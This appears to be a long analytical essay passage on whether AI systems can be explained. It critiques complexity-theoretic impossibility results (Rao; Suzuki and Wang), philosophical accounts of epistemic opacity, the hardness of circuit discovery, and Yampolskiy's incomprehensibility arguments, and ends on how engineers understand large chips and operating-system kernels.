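The gap theorem guarantees one error, but even a very large gap in complexity need not produce many more. For example, a short rule might sort black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels into two classes. Reversing its answer for 1,000 pictures picked at random almost certainly makes the function about 775,000 bits more complex, because that is how many bits it takes to identify those pictures among the 10²³⁶ possible ones. The original rule still describes the altered function correctly on all but one picture in 10²³³. The errors could matter a great deal, for instance if each of the 1,000 pictures opened a lock, but no ordinary test would find one.

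Rao gives a bound on the size of the error. For any explanation simpler than the system by more than the constant, the worst error is at least the smallest possible distance between a correct output and an incorrect one. If the outputs are yes and no, this means at least one wrong answer, which the gap theorem already shows. If they are scores with two decimal places, the bound is 0.01, whether the explanation is slightly simpler than the system or a million times simpler. If they can vary continuously, the bound is zero.

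For some functions, short explanations are wrong on many inputs. Consider a table that gives a random yes or no for each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs of 20 bits. Rao compares the number of short programs with the tiny chance that a given one matches at least three quarters of the table. It follows that explanations of up to about 18 per cent of the table's length, or 189,000 bits, are almost certainly wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims this even for explanations nearly as long as the whole table, but that is false, because a program that stores 90 per cent of the entries and answers "no" to everything else will be wrong on only about 5 per cent of inputs.

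Rao derives a trilemma for regulators from these theorems. They cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once, so they would have to limit how complex systems may be, set standards for tolerable error, or give up on understandable explanations. The proof relies on the claim that the error becomes non-negligible as the gap in complexity grows. But the bound on the error does not depend on the gap, and the altered picture-sorter has a huge gap with a negligible error rate. Rao also suggests that the European Union's AI Act may contain contradictory demands, but the theorems conflict only with a demand for an explanation that is both simple and free of any error, and Article 13 requires "sufficient transparency".

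### Explaining a small region

A global explanation covers every input, and a local one covers a single input or a small range. A local explanation can be much simpler than a global one of the same accuracy, and it never has to be more complex, because the global explanation also works locally. Describing the random table above in full takes about a million bits, but describing its answer to one question takes a single bit.

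Rao compares the two for functions whose output cannot change faster than some rate L as the inputs change. Suppose a network estimates the chance that a borrower will repay, its estimate changes by at most 0.5 per unit of change in the inputs, and we tolerate an error of 0.01. Then one number, such as 0.73, describes the network well enough for every applicant within 0.02 units of a given one. That number takes about seven bits to write down. It is an accurate local explanation by Rao's definition, though it gives the applicant no reason for the estimate.

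For larger neighbourhoods, Rao claims that the length of a local explanation still grows only with the logarithm of the radius. The proof divides the neighbourhood into small pieces and uses a program that returns the right value for each piece, but it doesn't count the bits needed to store those values. With ten inputs and a radius ten times the largest that a single value can cover, there are roughly 10¹⁰ pieces. The theorem therefore holds only for neighbourhoods small enough for a single value to cover.

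The global half of the comparison uses the same construction. Rao cuts the space of inputs into small cubes and stores one value for each. For grey pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, with L equal to 1 and a tolerated error of 0.1, this takes 140 slices along each of 784 dimensions, or more than 10¹⁶⁸² cubes. Rao infers that explanations become exponentially more complex as the number of inputs grows. But the cubes are only one way to describe the function. If the function is a network with a million 16-bit weights, its complexity cannot much exceed 16 million bits, however many pixels the picture has. Rao also states a lower bound for every function of this kind, to show that the exponential growth is unavoidable. The bound cannot hold for all of them, because a function with the same output everywhere satisfies the condition and has a very short, perfectly accurate explanation.

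### The quadrilemma

Rao's theorem applies regardless of how well a system performs. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, May 2026) connects the length of an explanation to the system's performance. Suzuki and Wang call their result a quadrilemma because four conditions cannot all hold together: the environment is complex, the system performs well, people can interpret the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful.

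Suzuki and Wang illustrate in a talk on the result how giving up one of these conditions makes another easy to meet. A chatbot that answers every question with "I am an AI" has a short and completely faithful explanation, but it performs badly. A chatbot that only has to repeat the user's words performs perfectly and is just as easy to explain, but its environment is simple. For a good general chatbot, the source code and weights are a completely faithful explanation that nobody can interpret. A simple formula that imitates the chatbot near one input may be easy to interpret, but it isn't completely faithful.

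The theorem itself is an inequality. For every prompt x and answer y,

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

- Q(y|x) is the probability that the system gives answer y to prompt x. The first term is zero if the system is certain to give that answer, and 10 bits if the probability is 1/1,024. Its average over prompts and the answers that users want measures performance, and a lower average is better.
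- The explanation e describes the system's behaviour on x. It is completely faithful if a fixed interpreting program can compute from it the probability of every possible answer, to any precision. It has |e| characters of at most L bits each, so L|e| is its length in bits. For plain English characters, L is 7. (This L has nothing to do with Rao's rate of change.)
- The third term is small, about 40 bits for an explanation of a million bits. It allows for marking where the explanation ends.
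- C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. Suzuki and Wang use its average as their measure of how complex the environment is.
- The constant c is negative. It covers the length of some fixed programs, including the interpreting program, and does not depend on the system, the prompt or the answer.

The proof turns an explanation into a program that prints the answer. Anyone with the explanation can compute the probability Q(y|x) of every answer y and build a code that gives likely answers short code words. The code word for y takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. The explanation, the code word and a fixed decoder are together enough to print y, so their total length is at least C(y|x). This total resembles the one in the minimum description length principle. If the answers are complex and the system predicts them well, the code word is short and the explanation must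 contain most of the bits.

The result also covers global explanations. A global explanation and a prompt together provide everything that a local explanation for that prompt would, so for any prompt, a global explanation cannot be shorter than the shortest local one by more than a constant.

### A model that recites a table

The inequality requires a long explanation for a model that has memorised a random table of a million bits and recites it on request. By the counting argument, the table almost certainly has no description more than 100 bits shorter than itself, so C(y|x) is about a million. The model is practically certain to recite the table correctly, so the first term is about zero. If we leave out the constant and the small third term, 7|e| must be at least a million, so the explanation needs at least roughly 143,000 characters.

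A worse model can have a shorter explanation. If the model stores only the first half of the table and outputs random values for the rest, the first term rises to 500,000 bits, and the bound on the explanation falls to about 71,000 characters. Such an explanation would consist of the stored half and a note that the model's other outputs are random.

Now suppose the model gives only one entry at a time, in reply to questions such as "What is entry 5,172?" Each answer is a single bit, which a program of a few characters can print. Applied to each prompt separately, the inequality no longer sets a minimum length for the explanation, although the model stores as much information as before. To recover the bound, we have to treat the million questions as one long prompt and the million answers as one long output. A global explanation allows us to calculate the probability of that output, so it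 again needs about 143,000 characters. Suzuki and Wang do not take this step, but without it their theorem gives no useful bound for systems that store many separate facts and output them in short answers.

### How much text the inequality requires

A program can always print an answer by containing it word for word, so C(y|x) can exceed the length of the answer by at most a constant. The same limit applies to the bound on the explanation. For an answer of 100 words, or about 600 characters, the inequality can require no more than about 600 characters of explanation. The point about global explanations doesn't raise this limit much, because the longest single answer then sets it.

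If a system always gives the same answer to the same prompt, quoting that answer meets the definition of a completely faithful local explanation, even though it explains nothing. A reader can compute the probability of every possible reply from the quotation, since it is one for the quoted answer and zero for all others. If the replies are partly random, the system is harder to describe, because a completely faithful explanation must give the exact probability of every reply the system might have made. That could take far more text, perhaps as much as the weights, but the inequality is only a lower bound and does not prove this.

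The constant weakens the bound further because it grows with the length of the interpreting program, which Suzuki and Wang do not limit. Their definition is meant to include explanations in ordinary language, but a program that turns English prose into exact probabilities would probably have to be something like a language model, with gigabytes of weights. With an interpreter that large, the inequality would impose no requirement for any answer shorter than gigabytes. If the interpreter already contained the system's weights, a single letter would be a completely faithful explanation. The inequality therefore limits only what an explanation has to add to what the interpreter already contains.

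Suzuki and Wang remark that their framework also covers a system's internal states, because we can append those states to the output and treat the result as a longer answer. This raises the ceiling. A network with 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations of 16 bits, produces about 2.1 million bits of internal states for every token. For a paragraph of 130 tokens, that is about 270 million bits, compared with 4,200 bits for the text. The ceiling is still no higher than the length of the weights plus a constant, since anyone with the weights, the prompt and any random numbers the system used can recompute the states.

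But this change removes the connection to performance. The first term compares the system's output with the answers users want, but users don't want any particular internal states. We could take the network's actual states as the desired ones, but its performance would then be perfect by definition. A network with random, useless weights would score just as well and be just as hard to explain. The remaining claim is close to Rao's theorem, that an exact account of complicated numbers can't be shorter than their shortest description.

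### Complexity without a long explanation

A system that gives complex answers can sometimes be explained briefly, even when no system could perform better. Suppose the task is to print a million fresh coin tosses. Almost every correct output is incompressible, but the best possible system gives each string the same probability, 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and one sentence explains this completely faithfully. The inequality still holds because its first term is a million bits. This case would refute the quadrilemma if "good performance" meant performing as well as the task allows, so the proof requires that the system can predict the particular answer.

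Suzuki and Wang recognise that randomness in the answers implies nothing about the length of explanations. To show that their bound can still constrain that length, they construct an environment with a single prompt and a single fixed, incompressible answer, which is the same case as the memorised table. A good answer to an ordinary question lies between these two cases. Part of its complexity comes from facts the system needs, which make the explanation longer. The other part comes from the choice among many acceptable wordings, which a good system makes at random and which adds nothing to the explanation's length.

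They also show why they measure the complexity of individual answers rather than of the whole environment. Suppose a simple rule assigns a probability to every answer, and we move a tiny amount of probability from one answer to an incompressible one. An exact description of the new rule has to identify the incompressible answer, so it can be as long as we like. But a system that ignores the change performs almost perfectly and has a short, completely faithful explanation. As with the altered picture-sorter, nearly all the complexity lies in details that almost never matter.

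Go takes great skill but is not complex in the theorem's sense. A short program can play it perfectly, so C(y|x) is small for every position and the inequality gives no useful bound. By Suzuki and Wang's definition, even the code and seed of a repeatable training run are a completely faithful explanation of a Go network. Running the program or repeating the training would take an enormous amount of computation. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they put no limit on running time and suggest such limits for further work.

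For language, they can only hypothesize that the environment is complex enough. They point out that nobody can compute their measure of complexity, and they argue from history that programs could not write acceptable text until large models arrived. They note that the quadrilemma would not be a problem if a short program could write such text. Their hypothesis is plausible for questions about obscure facts, because larger models know many of them. The historical argument is weaker for general ability, since nobody had a short program that played Go well until engineers found one that learns by playing against itself.

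### Must an interpretable explanation be short?

Suzuki and Wang don't need to define interpretability, because they can argue that it is impossible by showing that one of its necessary conditions can't be met. The condition they use is that an explanation must be short, because people can read and remember only so much. The record for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits, while a model with 7 billion weights has 28 billion bits even at only four bits per weight.

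These figures rule out the weights of even a small language model as an explanation, but they leave a wide range of shorter lengths undecided. The million-bit explanation of the table is more than four times as long as the memory record, but a person reading 238 words a minute could read it in a little over two hours. Whether it is too long depends on whether the reader has to remember it or only consult it.

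One objection is that people can understand a long text if it is regular, like "01" written a million times. Suzuki and Wang reply that a regular text always has a short equivalent, in this case one line of code. So if the theorem rules out every short explanation, it also rules out the long, regular ones. The reply is correct for any text that a short program can generate.

A text can be orderly even when its content is irregular, as a telephone directory is. No short program generates the numbers, but anyone who knows the alphabet can find one in seconds without having read the rest. An explanation of the reciting model could have the same form, with the line "the model recites the table below" followed by the table in numbered rows. It would be long, incompressible and completely faithful, and a reader could use it to answer any question about what the model will say. The reciting model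 is the case that best fits the theorem, but it is also a counterexample to the premise that an interpretable explanation must be short. Nobody knows whether a language model has an equally orderly explanation of any length.

### What regulators should assume

Suzuki and Wang conclude that, in most applications, developers should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. They say regulators should assume that explanations will always be incompletely faithful. They allow an exception where a simpler and less capable model is acceptable. Their advice is reasonable for current explanation methods, which do not aim at complete faithfulness. But the theorem does not justify "always", because it allows short, completely faithful explanations when the answers are simple, when their complexity comes only from chance, and when a short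 procedure generates them.

Incomplete faithfulness also covers both an explanation that is wrong about one picture in 10²³³ and one that is wrong half the time, and a regulator would want to treat them differently. Sarkar, in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, accepts that explanations may never catch up with the complexity of models, but considers this less of a problem than it seems, partly because a model can be useful even when both it and its explanation are incorrect. How useful it is depends on where the errors fall. An explanation can leave out most of a system's behaviour and still be exactly right about the one property an inspector needs to check. Suzuki and Wang leave to future work how to measure partial faithfulness and what limits apply to partly faithful explanations.

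## Incomprehensible in practice and incomprehensible in principle

The length of an explanation matters only because somebody has to read it, and readers differ in speed, memory, training and tools. To call a system incomprehensible, we therefore have to say who can't understand it and what prevents them. Philosophers developed a vocabulary for this while studying computer simulations, and later applied it to neural networks.

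### Opaque to whom, and when

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the standard definitions. A process is "epistemically opaque relative to a cognitive agent X at time t" exactly when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" in it. It is "essentially epistemically opaque to X" exactly when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. A long division is opaque to a child who has seen only the answer, until the child works through the steps. A weather forecast that takes a quadrillion calculations is essentially opaque to every human, because nobody lives long enough to go through them.

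Both definitions are relative to a knower, and the first is also relative to a time. The second isn't, but essential opacity need not be permanent, since Humphreys accepts that it would disappear if mathematicians found a formula to replace the long calculation. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, takes "essential" to mean that a knower has no realistic way around the constraints of the actual world. Humphreys treats essential opacity as a limit in practice rather than in principle, and dismisses talk of a computer that calculates everything in no time as "a philosophical fantasy". Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the idea to current language models and adds that the person responsible for a decision must be able to follow the steps in time to make it. For example, an engineer who could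 reconstruct a model's answer in a month would be no help to a doctor who has to act today.

Humphreys does not say which elements of a process are relevant. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) shows that a simulation might therefore not count as opaque, whether its elements are taken to be large or small. Large elements, such as the state of the simulated atmosphere on each day, are few enough for a scientist to know them all. There are too many small elements, such as single additions, to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters.

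Durán and Formanek (2018) offer an answer to the question of relevance in *Grounds for trust*. They treat a computation as an argument for its result, so the relevant elements are the argument's steps. Someone can fail to know these steps because they have no access to them or because they cannot survey them, that is, check them all. What counts as a step depends on what the person already knows. Someone who understands the circuit that adds two bits may treat each addition as a single step, and could justify every step of a program that only prints "hello world".

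Neural networks show why we must distinguish having access to a system's steps from being able to survey them. An engineer with the weights has complete access, because she can print every activation behind an answer, but nobody could check them all by hand in a lifetime. Under Durán and Formanek's final definition, a process is opaque to an agent who "doesn't have access to and can't survey" its steps. Requiring both failures would wrongly classify the network as transparent to the engineer, so either one must be enough for opacity.

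Durán and Formanek also call an argument surveyable if it is finite and someone can check it in finite time. Every answer from a network meets that condition, so the definition excludes none of them unless we limit the time allowed. They let that limit depend on the agent, and for human beings they take the common-sense view that time, space and mental capacity are limited. They reject logical possibility as the standard because it is logically possible for a person to check a quadrillion steps.

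Newman (2016), in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, denies that human limits make simulations opaque and blames poor software engineering instead. This is a fair complaint about code that people write, since they can divide it into parts that others can check separately. It applies much less to trained networks, because ordinary training does not aim to produce such parts.

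### The four-colour proof

The idea of surveyability comes from a dispute about a mathematical proof. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough for any map drawn on a plane, if countries that share a border must have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They drew up a list of more than 1,000 arrangements of neighbouring countries and showed that, if any map needed a fifth colour, the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of them. They also showed that it could not contain any of them, so no map needs a fifth colour.

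The last step required the computer. The largest arrangements on the list have a ring of 14 countries around them. If we ignore swaps of one colour for another, there are 199,291 ways to colour such a ring, and the proof has to cover each one. At one minute per colouring, a person would need 138 days without a break to check one of these arrangements.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this proof was of a new kind. Beisbart reports that Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand, which nobody could do for this one in a reasonable time. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians accept the theorem partly on evidence that computers work reliably, much as physicists accept an instrument's reading. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Appel and Haken had surveyed all the arrangements and simply used a computer to do it. On Teller's view, the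 computer is a tool for checking, like pencil and paper, and the proof is an ordinary one.

Later work reduced what people must take on trust. In the 1990s, a team of four mathematicians found a simpler proof with 633 arrangements. In 2005, Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a version in which a general proof-checking program verifies every step, including the correctness of the code that handles the arrangements. We now have to trust a small, well-tested checker instead of a large program written for one purpose. The theorem is about as certain as any in mathematics, but no human has gone through all the cases, so the proof remains unsurveyable in Tymoczko's sense.

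People can also understand a good deal of this proof. Its plan fits into a paragraph, and a mathematician can say what each case has to establish and can check any of the smaller ones by hand. But nobody can grasp why all the cases succeed. Appel and Haken designed their plan before they ran the computer. Training produces a network's calculations without a plan, so someone who inspects the network has less to help them understand it.

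### Trusting a result and understanding it

Durán and Formanek conclude from such cases that scientists can be justified in believing a result they cannot survey if the process behind it is reliable. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability: tests of the program against known solutions and real data, checks that small changes do not greatly alter the result, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) extends this account to machine learning and gives an example that shows its limits. A network that replaced part of a climate model was highly accurate in tests but failed once the sea surface warmed by more than 4 degrees, which was beyond anything in its training data. A good record supports trust only in cases similar to those already tried, and it can be hard to tell which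 cases are similar without an explanation.

Beisbart argues that checking every step of a simulation is not enough to understand it. He imagines a scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every calculation. She knows that at one step a certain quantity exceeded 0.8 and two others exceeded 0.1, and that at the next step the first quantity exceeded 1. She may still not realise that the earlier values are the reason for the later one, or know what would have happened if they had been different. Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

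On this account, knowing why is often fairly easy. One British climate model predicted that the sea would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist can explain the figure by citing the model's starting conditions and equations, and the evidence that the computer solved them accurately. Understanding requires more, such as being able to work out how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently. Likewise, "these weights, applied to this input, yield this output" correctly explains any answer a network gives, but it doesn't let a person predict the answer to a slightly different input without running the network again.

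### Which properties make a network opaque

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) asks which properties of neural networks make them opaque. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say, in general, why it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say, in general, how its weights resulted from the training data. Søgaard considers five possible causes: size, continuous values, nonlinearity, hidden units with no defined meaning, and training on small batches of examples in a particular order. He tests each one by adding it to a model generally considered transparent, such as a small decision tree, which is a nested series of yes-or-no questions.

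Most of the properties suspected of making a model opaque can be found in models that are easy to understand. A tree that asks whether someone is taller than five feet and older than 15 uses continuous quantities, and anyone can follow it. Another tree puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. This rule is nonlinear, since no weighted sum of colour and shape can separate the two classes, but it is just as easy to follow. A hidden unit that combines two inputs can be as easy to understand as mass, which is the product of volume and density. But no one could follow a tree with a million nested questions, so Søgaard concludes that size is sufficient for inference-opacity and that the other four properties are not. Training in a particular order is sufficient for training-opacity, unless the method guarantees the same result for every order.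 Even a network with two weights is training-opaque if nobody recorded the order of its training examples.

A large model is opaque only if it also lacks a shorter description that a reader could use. For example, a decision tree could ask for 20 binary digits in turn and answer "yes" if an odd number of them are 1. It would have 1,048,576 end points, but that one rule explains it completely. Søgaard also relies on this condition when appealing to problems in which no small set of factors decides the outcome.

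Søgaard also suggests, as a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque. This is plausible for networks that process each input once, because the number of steps is roughly proportional to the number of weights. It fails for short programs that run for a long time. Beisbart's example is the Game of Life, in which a few simple rules determine whether each cell on a grid lives or dies at the next step. The rules are quick to learn, but people find it very difficult to understand how they produce the outcomes after many steps. Language models also feed their output back in and repeat the calculation for every word, so there is more to follow than one would expect from the number of weights.

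### Five obstacles

A system that humans struggle to understand is not necessarily opaque to every possible knower. Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, distinguish fundamental opacity, which no possible knower could overcome, from contingent opacity, which someone might. Grünke (2022), in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, argues that opacity does not in principle prevent us from gaining knowledge from simulations, but that the difficulty of saying what a network has learned could be a source of fundamental opacity. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, also holds that some opacity in computing does not come from the knower's limitations. To judge such claims, we need to separate five situations that people may have in mind when they call a system too complex to understand.

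**The description is long but regular.** A multiplication table for all pairs of six-digit numbers has 810 billion lines, too many for anyone to read. A child who has learned long multiplication can fill in any line and explain why it is correct.

A description can be long and irregular but still easy to look things up in. For example, if a land register lists a million plots in numerical order, a reader who halves the remaining range at each step will find any plot in about 20 steps. Questions about the whole register, such as who owns the most land, are harder because they require reading every entry.

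**A short description exists, but nobody can feasibly find it.** An example is the output of a pseudorandom generator whose secret key, or seed, we don't know. A 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a machine that tried 10¹⁸ of them every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. Under the usual cryptographic assumptions, no feasible shortcut exists. Anyone who has the seed can reproduce the output at once, and they need not be more intelligent than the people who can't make sense of it.

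**No short description exists.** A record of a million bits of radio noise is almost certainly incompressible, by the counting argument, for a superhuman reader as much as for us. But incompressibility only rules out shortening the record. A reader can still look up the 5,000th bit and explain in one sentence where the bits came from.

Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns only what programs compute, then no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints the number 7. To find out whether some program P eventually stops, we could write a new program that runs P with its output suppressed and then prints 7. The new program would print 7 exactly when P stops, so we could use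 the checker to find out whether any program stops. Turing proved that no general method can do this, so the checker can't exist.

Only the last two obstacles are the same for every reader. A reader can still inspect an incompressible text, and Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs but does not make any particular program impossible to understand. Programmers regularly prove properties of programs they have written, usually because they wrote them in a way that makes the proof possible.

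### Finite, but too large to check

Rice's theorem relies on programs that may run forever. But a network with fixed weights and a maximum input length takes a limited number of steps to produce each output and has a finite number of possible inputs, so trying every input would answer any question about which outputs it can produce.

This method is useless for a language model. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and accepts inputs of up to 100,000 tokens. Each position in an input can hold any of 10⁵ tokens, so there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ inputs of full length. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom were a computer that had tested 10²⁰ inputs a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested fewer than 10¹¹⁸ inputs. There are 10¹²⁰ possible inputs of just 24 tokens, which is about one sentence.

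The distinction weakens when engineers let a model write notes to a file and read them again. With unlimited storage, the model and file together could carry out any computation, as a Turing machine can with its unlimited tape, and Rice's theorem would apply. Real storage is finite, so a complete check remains possible in principle, but it would have to cover even more cases.

Nobody needs to try every case if there is a better method. For example, a one-page proof shows that the multiplication rule is correct for all 810 billion lines. For networks, the practical question is whether any method can answer questions about them in a reasonable number of steps.

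### How hard it is to find an explanation

Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked efficiently, and a problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would yield efficient methods for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem can be solved efficiently, which is equivalent to the conjecture P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

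*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies this theory to the search for circuits, the subsets of a network's parts that are supposed to carry out a behaviour. The paper studies networks of simple successive layers. One problem it considers is whether a network contains a circuit, of at most a given size, that produces the same output as the full network on a given input when every other neuron is switched off. Checking a proposed circuit takes a single run, but finding one may be much harder, since a network with only 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10⁹⁰.

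Adolfi and colleagues prove that many versions of this question are NP-hard. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow, and for many of the hard versions they also rule out efficient methods guaranteed to come close to the best answer. They also find that local and global circuits differ in difficulty. A circuit that looks faithful in tests can fail on other inputs.

They also identify more modest questions that can be answered efficiently. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal would destroy that behaviour, even if other neurons in the circuit are superfluous. To find one, suppose we arrange the neurons in a row and switch them off one after another. The behaviour is present at the start and absent at the end, so at some point switching off one more neuron destroys it. We can find such a point among a billion neurons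 in about 30 tests by testing the halfway point and repeatedly halving the range.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló and colleagues (2020) had earlier compared how hard it is to answer questions about inputs for networks and for simpler models. One question was which smallest set of facts about a loan applicant settles the decision regardless of the other facts. If the decision depends on a sum of points, we can rank the facts by how much each could change the total and take them from the top until the decision is settled. For networks in general, this question is also NP-hard.

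For the brain, the difficulty is the number of experiments needed. In *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, Ramaswamy (2019) imagines a scientist who can silence any set of neurons in an animal and see whether a behaviour survives. He poses six questions, such as which neurons form the smallest set sufficient for the behaviour, and argues that someone with a comprehensive understanding could answer all of them quickly. He concludes that, unless P = NP, any general method for answering any one of them needs a number of experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Most of the animals he considers have more neurons than seconds in their lives, so at one experiment a second there isn't time for even one experiment per neuron.

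His proof does not fully support his conclusion. P ≠ NP would rule out methods whose steps grow as a fixed power of the number of neurons, but ruling out growth rates between that and exponential takes a stronger assumption. The proof also limits only the combined amount of experiment and calculation, so a method with few experiments and an enormous amount of calculation would not contradict it. For an artificial network, we know every weight and can copy the network as often as we like, so calculation is the only obstacle.

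These theorems concern the worst case. Unless P = NP, no efficient method works for every network, because some networks can be built to encode hard logical puzzles. The theorems don't show that trained networks resemble those constructions. Ramaswamy acknowledges this, but he notes that the hard circuits in his proof look rather simple and expects more complex ones to be at least as hard. Training gives a reason to be cautious about that inference. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of three units can fit a given set of examples. Engineers can still train networks with trillions of weights, because they accept good weights instead of the best ones and because their examples aren't designed to be hard.

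Adolfi and colleagues argue that worst-case analysis is justified because we know too little about which networks are easy to explain. They add that the circuits researchers find in practice are often unfaithful, which suggests the difficulty is real. But the circuits could also be unfaithful because the search methods are poor or because no small circuit exists.

Hardness results also matter less if we don't insist on the smallest circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that estimates the connections between parts of a language model and derives a circuit from them. The computation required grows roughly with the square of the number of locations examined, so twice as many locations take about four times as much. This is consistent with the theorems, because an efficient method can produce useful circuits without guaranteeing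 that they are the smallest. For someone trying to understand a behaviour, a circuit of 60 parts may be nearly as good as one of 50.

### Is some AI incomprehensible to any human?

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) makes a much broader claim. He argues that advanced AI systems will make some decisions for which no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation, "even in principle". He supports this with several arguments from mathematics and psychology.

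One argument for incomprehensibility in principle is based on treating an explanation as lossless compression. We can encode a decision, together with the data and the model behind it, as a whole number, and a counting proof shows that some whole numbers have no shorter description. But the proof does not show that the numbers for actual decisions are among them. Also, just as an explanation of a car crash doesn't have to reproduce the car, an explanation of a decision doesn't have to reproduce the whole model.

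A person can understand a system that has more possible states than any brain. A mechanical counter with enough digits is one example, because a single rule, "add one and carry", explains all of its behaviour. This counts against the argument that a human mind, which has a finite number of possible states, cannot fully understand a mind with many more. The number of states a brain can have limits how many of a system's states a person could tell apart from memory, but understanding a system rarely requires that.

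Yampolskiy also predicts a barrier at concepts that would require an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored so high. IQ scores measure a person's rank in a population. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, a rank that the statistical model assigns to fewer than one person in 10²³. The absence of such scores follows from how psychologists construct the scale, so it isn't evidence either way about whether some concepts are too hard for everyone. We can reasonably suspect that such concepts exist, since a dog will never understand algebra. But people can write things down, divide up work and build on what others have found, so we can't infer much about what humanity can understand from what one unaided person can.

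The last mathematical argument uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Yampolskiy maps decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the mapping need not preserve what the decisions are about, which undermines most of the argument. The record of a program's run is always an exact proof of why it gave a certain output. Gödel's theorem could matter if we asked for a proof that a decision was the best of infinitely many, but a system can make a decision without such a proof, and we can explain how it did so.

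The remaining claim is about practice. Near the end of the paper, Yampolskiy compares people to simple automata that cannot do what more powerful machines do, but grants that people belong to the more powerful class "theoretically, given infinite time". Incomprehensibility in practice is essential opacity in Humphreys's sense, relative to human beings and their present tools, and some systems already have it. None of these arguments settles whether every useful explanation of a particular decision would be too long or too difficult.

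Yampolskiy's example of an ideal explanation is a chess program that justifies a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, and in some of these positions the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force mate. A full justification of the first move must include an answer to every possible defence, which is far more than anyone could read. Strong players who go through the best line find most of its moves inexplicable. The rules are simple, the result is certain, and a computer can look up the reply to any defence, but so far nobody can explain in human terms why the winning move wins. There may be a plan that someone will recognise, or the only reason may be that every alternative fails, but nobody has proved either.

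## How engineers understand machines that no one person can hold in mind

A computer chip can have billions of parts, and an operating system can have millions of lines of code. Nobody knows all of them, but engineers can usually explain why these systems behave as they do. By contrast, some winning moves in chess endings have no known explanation, even though the rules are simple.

The chipmaker NVIDIA says that Rubin, its processor for AI work, has 336 billion transistors, or electrical switches. Someone who looked at one transistor a second would need about 10,600 years to see them all. But the chip contains 224 copies of a unit called a streaming multiprocessor, each with at most 1.5 billion transistors, and an engineer who understood one copy would understand all 224. Each copy is built largely from repeated smaller circuits.

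Software contains much less repetition. The Linux kernel is the part of the Linux operating system that manages memory, files and devices for all other programs. The technology writer sk counted about 43.2 million lines in a 2026 test version, including comments and blank lines (*Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*). In the slightly older version 6.19, daroc (2026) counted 19.2 million lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines, in C, the kernel's main language (*Lines by C vs Rust*). Someone who read the 43.2 million lines at two seconds each, eight hours a day, would finish in about eight years, and by then much of the text would be out of date. Corbet (2026) reports in *Development statistics for 6.19* that 2,141 developers made 14,344 changes for that version in about ten weeks, or some 200 changes a day.

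### Modules, interfaces and layers

Engineers divide such machines into modules, which people can design and check separately. A module's interface is the set of ways other parts can use it, and its specification states what it must do when they use it.

A one-bit adder handles one column of a sum in binary. It takes a digit from each number and a carry from the column to the right, and produces a digit of the answer and a carry for the next column. That makes only 2³ = 8 cases, which anyone can check by hand. A chain of 64 such adders can add any two 64-digit binary numbers. There are 2¹²⁸ such pairs, or about 3 × 10³⁸, so nobody could test them all. But if every adder handles its eight cases correctly and passes on its carry, the whole sum must be right, and the same proof works for a chain of any length.

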